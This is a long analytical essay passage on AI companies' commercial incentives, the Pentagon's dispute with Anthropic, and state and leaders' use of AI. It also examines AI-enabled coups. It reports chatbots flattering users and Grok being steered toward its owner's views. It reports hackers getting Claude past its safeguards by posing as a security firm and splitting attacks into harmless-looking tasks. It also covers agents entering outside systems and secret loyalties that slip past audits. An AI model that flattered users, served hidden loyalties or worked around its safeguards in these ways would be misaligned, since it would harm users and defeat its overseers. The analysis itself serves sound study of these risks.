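On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, about what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but forbade it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

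Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The company called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, which is hard to reconcile with so many approvals. Reuters had obtained the rules but no records of conversations, so its report doesn't show how many children were affected.

The evidence of motive is indirect. Reuters reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, scolded managers for releasing companion chatbots too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. In January 2026 New Mexico, which was suing Meta, published internal messages in which safety staff objected to letting minors have romantic chatbots. The state said Zuckerberg had rejected their advice. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively and that even those showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep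 explicit chatbots away from younger users.

According to The New Republic, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation after the Reuters report, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety. Within weeks Meta said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. In August 2026 a large settlement with state attorneys general resolved claims about teenagers and Meta's social networks. Bernard and Hendrix see many of the same claims in the suits against OpenAI, including that the company created dependency and collected children's data without proper consent.

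### Why companies see the gain before the harm

In each case the company could measure use within days, while the harm was rarer, appeared later and fell mostly on other people. Suppose that in its test of HH, OpenAI had given the old version to 10,000 people and HH to another 10,000, and that 50 percent of the first group and 52 percent of the second returned each day. Chance would seldom produce that difference of 200 people. Suppose HH also raised the share of users with signs of psychosis by half, from the 0.07 percent in OpenAI's later estimate. The HH group would then include about ten such people instead of seven, which could easily be chance. To find them, OpenAI would also have had to search the conversations for signs of distress, but at the time its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

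The company also pays for only part of the harm. If a user loses $100 and there is a 10 percent chance of a successful lawsuit, the company will pay $10 on average, probably years later. The women in Grok's pictures often weren't customers, so they could not punish xAI by leaving.

This calculation depends on how the company earns its money. Imagine that an hour of conversation costs 2 cents in computing and brings in 5 cents from advertisements. A user who talks for 100 extra hours a month adds $3 to profit. With a flat subscription of $20, those extra hours cost the company $2 and bring in nothing. A company that sells subscriptions therefore gains more from users being too fond of the chatbot to cancel than from the time they spend talking to it.

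OpenAI began showing advertisements to its free users in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there, resigned over the decision and warned that OpenAI might optimise for engagement, as social media companies have. Advertisers may also value what people tell a chatbot. *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (Batt, 2026) describes a suit that accused Perplexity, Meta and Google of disclosing chatbot conversations for targeted advertising, but the plaintiff dropped it before any court tested the claim.

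Selling to businesses weakens the incentive to keep people talking to a chatbot, since employers want the work done, but doesn't remove it. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home will ask for it at work. Anthropic also admits that the effects of regular use on mental health are not yet fully understood.

### Money spent on the rules

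A company can also reduce its share of the cost by influencing the law. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* cites Senator Cynthia Lummis as saying that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agrees with a bill she sponsors that would give AI companies immunity from some civil suits. With immunity, the company's expected payment of 10 in the example would fall towards zero, but the user would still lose 100.

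The largest industry committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged, mostly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Brockman and his wife. It wants one set of national rules instead of differing state laws. Meta had put about $65 million into its own committees by early 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic may believe in those safeguards, but it could also gain from rules that it already follows and its rivals do not.

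The AI industry's political committees copied Fairshake, which spent heavily on the 2024 elections for the cryptocurrency industry. Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer that evidence of Fairshake swinging any elections is weak and that its influence was mostly marketing. A committee that supports likely winners can claim credit for victories it did not cause. The threat of spending may matter more than the spending itself, because it may deter legislators from introducing bills at all, an effect that would not appear in voting records.

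Legislation is a better measure of what the money achieved, and the results are mixed. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, as its first target. The next month the governor signed a weaker version of the act than the legislature had passed. By November 2026 Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, as The New Republic notes, which left the industry without the national rules it wanted and its opponents without federal safeguards. Having no law still suits a company that mainly wants to avoid new duties.

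Efforts to protect children had some success despite the spending. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that makes companion chatbots remind users regularly that they are not human. He vetoed a stricter bill that companies had lobbied against. Critics also had a serious objection to that bill, which they considered much too broad, so the veto alone does not show that the companies' money was decisive.

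### Greed or error?

Lawyers suing OpenAI say it put profit before safety, as Tech Justice Law (2026) does in announcing its October suits. A bad outcome and a profitable company don't support that charge unless the lawyers also show that someone with authority knew of the danger and rejected a safer option for money or growth.

By this standard, the April update looks mostly like an error. OpenAI withdrew the update, HH, within days, even though users in the test had returned more often. But OpenAI was good at detecting what users liked and poor at detecting what hurt them, and a company in that position will tend to make mistakes that increase use. Keeping the March version for just over three more months was closer to recklessness, because OpenAI knew that version flattered people, even if it didn't yet know how badly this affected some of them.

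xAI comes closer to a knowing sale. By 9 January governments had complained and the images were public, yet xAI left the feature on for people who paid. Meta's approval process rules out a careless slip by one employee, but approval shows only that the staff accepted the rule. A record of their reasons would reveal whether they were thinking of growth.

In June 2025, eight months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's systems flagged the alleged shooter's account. The company closed the account without telling the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports allegations that safety staff wanted to alert the police and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI calls the allegations about its decision false and denies that public relations played any part. Internal messages could show whether OpenAI protected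 its image at the public's expense or its staff misjudged a threat, as police forces also do.

The New Republic cites a March 2026 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which only two of ten chatbots, one of them Claude, consistently refused to help plan violent attacks. Claude competes with the other eight for many of the same customers, so competition did not force them to be less careful. But Anthropic earns more of its money from businesses, so it may lose less when its chatbot refuses a request.

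### From consumer harm to catastrophe

Some plaintiffs now connect these harms with larger ones. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over its testing of autonomous agents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) brings claims under a California consumer-protection law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents attacked or entered outside computer systems. It seeks a court order rather than damages.

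The same law may cover both kinds of harm, but the companies' incentives differ. Flattery brings people back to a chatbot, but a developer earns nothing when its agent breaks into a hospital database. Developers risk that kind of harm because capable agents are valuable and because they are in a hurry. They also have a stronger reason to prevent a catastrophe, which would cost them far more than a lawsuit over one death, at least up to the point of bankruptcy. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks could already stop a launch, but its checks on the chatbot's personality could not.

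The companies were also able to correct these products because the damage was visible and came in many separate cases. OpenAI withdrew HH after four days, and xAI restricted Grok after two weeks. A developer that lost control of a much more capable system might not get a chance to correct its mistake. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 is the part of the GPT-4o case most likely to recur, because the company gave good test scores more weight than the unease of experienced testers who couldn't yet quantify the problem.

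## How governments press developers and use AI for national advantage

OpenAI, xAI and Meta wanted more users, and no government told them to relax their safeguards. But a government can push a developer to go faster or drop a limit, for instance by making a contract depend on it. A government can also use AI to harm people itself, and then it matters little whether the developer rushed. The best-documented case of pressure is the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which produced public statements, contracts and two court rulings.

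### The two uses Anthropic refused

At the start of 2026, the American military was using Claude on classified networks for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

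He objected to surveillance on principle. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not have addressed his concern. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer to help make them more reliable.

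The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to meet its demands. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials said they might otherwise both blacklist the company and force it to hand over the technology. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to security. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which barred its products from the Pentagon's contracts.

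Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the American military was still using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. This makes it harder to believe that officials saw the software as an urgent danger, although an army can't replace a widely used system immediately.

### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. Google followed in April, and by 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out part of its contract. Google has not confirmed its terms, but The Information reported them, and eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes that reporting.

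| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surveillance of Americans** | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | Should not be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| **Autonomous weapons** | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | The AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Should not be used for them without appropriate human oversight |
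| **Safety filters** | Anthropic keeps its safeguards | OpenAI has full discretion | Google helps adjust them at the government's request |

The Decoder reports that OpenAI added the ban on purchased data on 2 March, after a public backlash in which Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. The new clause addressed one of Amodei's main complaints, so the Pentagon was willing to accept this kind of limit from another supplier. But the clause covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves room for argument over whether it applies to information the military collects by accident and then uses.

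The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract depends on rules that the Pentagon can partly write itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. The wording OpenAI has published gives a date for the Pentagon directive on testing autonomous systems, but none in the clause on human control. OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in data centres, because it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This makes it harder to use the models in such weapons, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network.

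Google appears to have kept less control. Its deal with the Pentagon reportedly gives it no right to veto lawful government decisions. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried for two months to prevent the deal, called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* attributes the phrase "any lawful government purpose" to one anonymous source. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed similar wording with an unnamed source, who may have been the same person. Google can still turn down work, and according to Tom's Hardware, it left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

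Most of the other contracts are secret. In July, Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in them. Secrecy weakens a developer that wants to hold out for a limit, because it can't tell whether its rivals obtained the same limit or gave it up. OpenAI did ask the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk.

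### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government argues that elected officials and the people they appoint should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Voters can't remove Anthropic's founders as they can a president. Aircraft makers don't choose the military's targets. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic's limits could endanger military operations. Some soldiers might die if a model they depended on refused an order.

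Amodei accepts much of this argument, including that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it may choose suppliers who share its views. He disagrees about what a supplier must sell. He also thinks the law has not caught up with what AI can do with purchased data. Congress has not passed rules that would settle the matter. Until it does, "any lawful use" leaves most of the decision to the officials who run the Pentagon, a narrower group than "elected officials" suggests.

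The argument about democratic control is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop military contractors from using Claude. A contractor that uses Claude for office work gives Anthropic no say over military operations. If the Pentagon had no interest in the two uses, it gave up little by excluding them, although officials might reasonably have feared that the next supplier would ask for many more exceptions.

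### Two rulings on the same facts

Anthropic sued over both designations, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them. The law behind it concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She concluded that officials had violated the company's freedom of speech by acting from a "desire to make a public example" of it. She called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

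On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might manipulate a product. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

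According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would break its terms of use. The second point is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, unless he meant only operations that went ahead. But the government's evidence had weaknesses. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

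Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but they disagree about the government's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that Lin saw the government's action as punishment for public criticism, while the appeals court saw it as a response to a refused contract term. On either account, the government put pressure on a developer because the developer would not remove a limit.

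The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, and Lin's order still blocks the other designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

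Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, much broader limits than the two exceptions Amodei had described. Anthropic may have understated its restrictions in public, or the Pentagon may be punishing a narrower refusal than it claims.

### Speed as national policy

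The Pentagon demanded fewer limits on use, not a faster release, but officials have also asked for speed directly. Hegseth wrote in an order to bring AI into military systems that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Officials rarely state so openly that they accept less safety in exchange for speed. But the order was an instruction to the military, and it does not show that any developer shortened its tests as a result.

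The White House has rejected calls for a slowdown. Soon after taking office in 2025, Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies. When the heads of the leading developers backed a slower pace in September 2026, he answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. He then signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, so the administration will accept some precautions as long as they don't slow American developers.

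Governments seeking national advantage can also restrict developers. The Commerce Department placed export restrictions on two Anthropic models and lifted them in late June 2026. While such restrictions last, a company loses foreign sales and has less to gain from releasing a model early. They may still be a poor safety measure, because a model that is dangerous to use or test is also dangerous in its home country.

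Developers sometimes adopt the argument for national advantage without any visible government order. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika of Google wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. Google signed its classified Pentagon deal 14 months later. The explanation may be sincere, but the change also opened a large market to Google, and the public record does not show how much each motive mattered.

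### States that use AI against people

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged "with high confidence" to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in for four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also invented some results, such as passwords that did not work.

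Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, so it is a good source on the group's methods. Its attribution of the group to China may be correct, but is less certain because it rests mainly on the company's word. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement, and outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let them check. Anthropic also benefits from the story, since it campaigns for export controls against China and sells Claude for cyber defence.

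The evidence about surveillance in Xinjiang, in western China, is stronger because it comes from several sources. Police there use a system that gathers data from checkpoints, cameras and telephones and flags people as suspicious. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's mobile app and found that it flagged lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity. Later that year the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese documents. According to these, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. China called the documents fabricated. The system is much simpler than a frontier model, so a government can do great harm without the latest AI.

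Democracies also use such tools. In April 2025 the American immigration agency ICE gave the software company Palantir a $30 million contract for a system to help select people for deportation and track their departures. Federal contract records confirm the purchase and its purpose, but they don't show how often the system picks the wrong person or how much it relies on AI.

The best-confirmed case of an influence operation using AI is Russian. In July 2024 the US Justice Department seized two web domains and identified 968 accounts on X that it linked to software for creating false personas with AI. It said an employee of the state broadcaster RT had developed the network and that an officer of Russia's security service had helped run it. Canadian and Dutch agencies joined the US in issuing a technical warning about the software. No trial has tested these allegations, and the seizure does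 not show that the accounts changed anyone's mind.

In May 2024 OpenAI and Meta each traced a network of fake accounts to Stoic, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The New York Times then reported, citing officials and documents, that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for the campaign, which aimed to win American lawmakers' support for the war in Gaza. The claim that the ministry was the client rests on that newspaper's reporting alone, and the ministry denied it.

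Targeting is the hardest use to check, because armies keep both the systems and the results secret. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited six intelligence officers who had used Lavender, an AI system that they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said soldiers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, despite knowing that around 10 percent of the names were wrong. If both figures were right and applied to the whole list, some 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants and that the system is a database for comparing intelligence. The officers' accounts are good evidence that the system existed, but outsiders have no records to check the numbers against.

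Arbel and Tokson write that both sides in Ukraine use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Amodei describes the weapons there as only partially autonomous. Both descriptions could be accurate, since operators may not often let a drone attack alone even if it can. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That report does not establish what Claude did or whether it contributed to any harm.

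These governments had different aims. Espionage and targeting are meant to gain an advantage over an enemy, but the Xinjiang system is meant to control people within China. China would have had the same reasons to build it without an American rival, so slowing a race between the two countries would do little about it.

### Are the United States and China racing to the same goal?

American politicians of both parties say the United States and China are in an AI race. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, summarise the strongest argument for joining the race, made by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He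 thinks a country with a large lead could use part of it to work on safety when the most dangerous work began, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

That argument holds only if a government would slow down once it was ahead, and American officials have not said how large a lead would be enough. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner must assume China would not attack first. Even a safe American monopoly could give too much power to someone inside the United States.

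In 2017 China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but much of its policy concerns the use of AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) for AI and cloud computing over three years, about 6 percent of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, though the two amounts cover different periods. American chip controls also limit what Chinese companies can buy, so low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than weak ambition.

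Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal, so at least some Chinese companies share the aim of American ones. It is less clear whether the Chinese government does. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge and concludes that the story that it is trying to do so is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think that some of those people probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose. They compare the technology industry, which does much of the lobbying, to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats out of self-interest. However, public statements would not reveal a secret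 Chinese programme, and a company's claim can be true even if the company has a selfish reason to repeat it.

The American government is also inconsistent. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues count as evidence against a steady policy of racing. The decision could equally mean that the government sometimes cares more about Nvidia's revenue than about the race. Some officials may also hope to keep China dependent on American chips.

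### Is there anything to win?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that two countries could not have a real AI race even if both wanted one, because there is no finish line. The United States won the race to the Moon by landing there, but a country would have to defend an advantage in AI forever. It could win permanently only by conquering its rival or destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, and few politicians say they want either.

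They also argue that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Developers also train models on their rivals' answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If leading developers' advances help others catch up, American companies that rush ahead also speed up AI development in China.

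Parts of Arbel and Tokson's argument are weaker. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no finishing line either, and they still race when the danger seems low enough. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, where success depends on factories and experience. Since frontier AI needs those chips, part of the American lead may outlast the lead in software. They also overstate China's growth in electricity capacity, writing that it added more in 2024 than the entire American grid has. China added roughly 430 gigawatts, about a third of the American total.

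The main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. Suppose China is six months behind and AI capability, on some scale, doubles every six months, so American models are twice as capable. If AI systems sped up their own development until capability doubled every month, a six-month lead would make American models 64 times as capable. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent this, and think a follower would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. They may be right, but a government has a reason to hurry if it sees even a modest chance that self-improvement would give the leader a large, lasting advantage.

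On current evidence, the two countries are competing over chips, markets and weapons, and their companies are competing to build the best models. There is much less evidence that both governments are racing to build superintelligence, and most of it comes from American speeches.

### How belief in a race can start one

A false belief that a rival is racing could still become true. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive investment looks aggressive to the other and provokes more investment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each country values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Both countries do best if neither races. But if a country thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, it expects 4(1 − *p*) from holding back and 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* from racing. Racing is better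 when *p* exceeds one third, so a government could decide to race even if it thought its rival would probably hold back.

In these circumstances, speeches about dominance are dangerous even if nobody acts on them, because they raise the other side's estimate of *p*. Fear of defeat adds to the danger. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. This corresponds to high enmity in Armstrong's model. A government might also consider attacking a rival's data centres before it was too late, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would lightly attack a nuclear power.

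Talks could lower each side's estimate. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Reuters. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names are only weak evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that superintelligence is mainly an American theme, because Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the term.

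The announcement commits the two governments to talk but doesn't limit what either may build. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an escaped AI agent broke into a Chinese network, for example, American officials could quickly tell Beijing that they had not ordered an attack. Beijing could more easily decide whether to believe them if it could inspect some of the evidence.

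## When owners and leaders can turn AI to their own ends

No one has used AI to seize control of a country, so the evidence consists of scenarios and smaller precedents. In the scenarios, a president, a general or the head of a company uses AI to take power that nobody granted. The precedents include chatbots that repeated the views of an owner or a government, a quarrel among OpenAI's founders over who would control AGI, and a board that dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back. Leaders who seize power may be acting against the state or company they are supposed to serve, whereas the Pentagon and the police in Xinjiang used AI on behalf of a state.

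### Taking power without followers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, begins its argument with the observation that rulers and plotters have always depended on other people, who can refuse. In August 1991, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, legislators voted it down within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

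If AI systems did the work of these soldiers, and of officials and company staff, a leader would need far fewer people to agree. Davidson and colleagues fear AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems secretly loyal to someone, and a small group with sole access to the strongest models. These could lead to a sudden coup or let an elected leader dismantle courts and elections step by step.

Open obedience becomes dangerous if governments give AI systems work such as flying armed drones or processing arrests and the systems follow illegal orders from the top. Governments have not gone nearly that far. The best models of late 2026 fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an office employee, and people still do nearly all of an army's work.

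Anyone who controls only software also lacks physical force. Police could cut off a data centre's electricity, and a chief executive without soldiers could not stop them. This makes a coup by a technology company unlikely in the next few years. The obstacle is smaller for a president, who already commands an army and may need AI only to replace the units that would refuse to take part. Davidson and colleagues expect that robots and autonomous weapons could eventually supply the force as well.

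AI could make a plot much easier long before it replaced everyone involved. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.6 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 77 percent. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, so 0.6 percent is probably too low, but a plot that needs fewer people is still much easier to keep secret.

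Davidson and colleagues want developers to build AI that refuses to help anyone stage a coup. Anthropic included such a rule in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. However, the constitution does not cover some of the company's specialised models, and the people who wrote the rule could train a model without it. Governments may also not want the rule. In its dispute with Anthropic, the American government cited Claude's refusals at one agency as a reason to distrust the company.

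### Loyalties that nobody can see

An AI system with a secret loyalty is covertly disposed to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. A general might confirm that a military system obeys the chain of command without discovering that it would side with someone else in a crisis. A secret loyalty could help with a coup only if it survived later training and testing, and if important institutions came to rely on the system before anyone discovered the loyalty.

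*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that outside audits mostly missed secret loyalties deliberately built into experimental models, while checks of training data did better. Nobody has publicly identified a secret loyalty in a product on sale. There may be none, but if audits usually miss them, the lack of reports is weak evidence that none exist.

*AI Integrity* (2026) says that sophisticated secret loyalties are among the hardest forms of sabotage to carry out and require access from inside the company. This rules out most criminals and foreign spies, but not senior executives. Executives might face unprecedented temptation during a sudden jump in capability, when their systems could do things that no one else's could. The law might not deter them. American prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking,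 but according to *AI Integrity*, its use is untested against employees who subvert a model through legitimate access.

A better deterrent is that employees of AI companies leak information. OpenAI employees told reporters about shorter safety tests, rejected requests for chips and the flattering version of GPT-4o. Many people work on a frontier model, and anyone who secretly trained it to be loyal to them would have to hide that loyalty from everyone able to find it. This protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the research, because fewer employees will understand why a new model behaves as it does.

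### Keeping the strongest models for a few

A small group could also gain an advantage if only its members could use the most capable systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that governments know too little about what in-house models can do and how companies use them, so people with privileged access could prepare a coup quickly and in secret. It also describes how, more slowly and without any plot, a government could come to depend on a company's AI for its most important operations, and the company's advice could gradually replace decisions by elected bodies.

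Rival developers are the main obstacle to exclusive access, because no company is far ahead of the others. If the head of one company turned its best model against the state, officials could ask another company for help. AI companies also have few of the weapons and supplies needed for a coup, and little knowledge of which officers will follow which orders.

Davidson and colleagues reply that a small lead could become a large one if AI automated AI research. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's AI capabilities improving about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the change to the company's use of AI in its own research and saw no clear bottleneck ahead. But a rival that sped up just as much would keep pace, so METR's finding does not show that Anthropic is pulling away.

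Competition between companies offers no protection if a single government controls them all. A national project like the one an American commission recommended in 2024 might reduce the pressure to hurry, but if a president abused the project's AI, courts and legislators would have no independent system to use. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest capabilities. This conflicts with the suggestion that governments should limit the number of developers to make a race safer. A country with few developers could still reduce the danger by giving its legislature and courts their own access to the strongest systems, though this would also create more opportunities to steal them.

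Would-be dictators must also be able to trust their AI, since a system with its own goals might keep the power for itself. As developers get better at making AI obey, they are less likely to lose control of it, but it also becomes more useful to someone planning a coup. There is no good estimate of how likely a coup is. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about centralisation of power, which covers much more than coups.

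### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

Much milder forms of loyalty have already appeared in chatbots. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said a new employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about, in answers to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions.

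Musk also openly asked for different answers. On 10 July he complained when Grok named misinformation as part of the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and promised to fix the answer. The next day Grok named low birth rates instead, one of his regular themes. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that updates between May and July moved more than half of the answers to the right. About a third moved to the left, so Musk's control over the model was far from complete.

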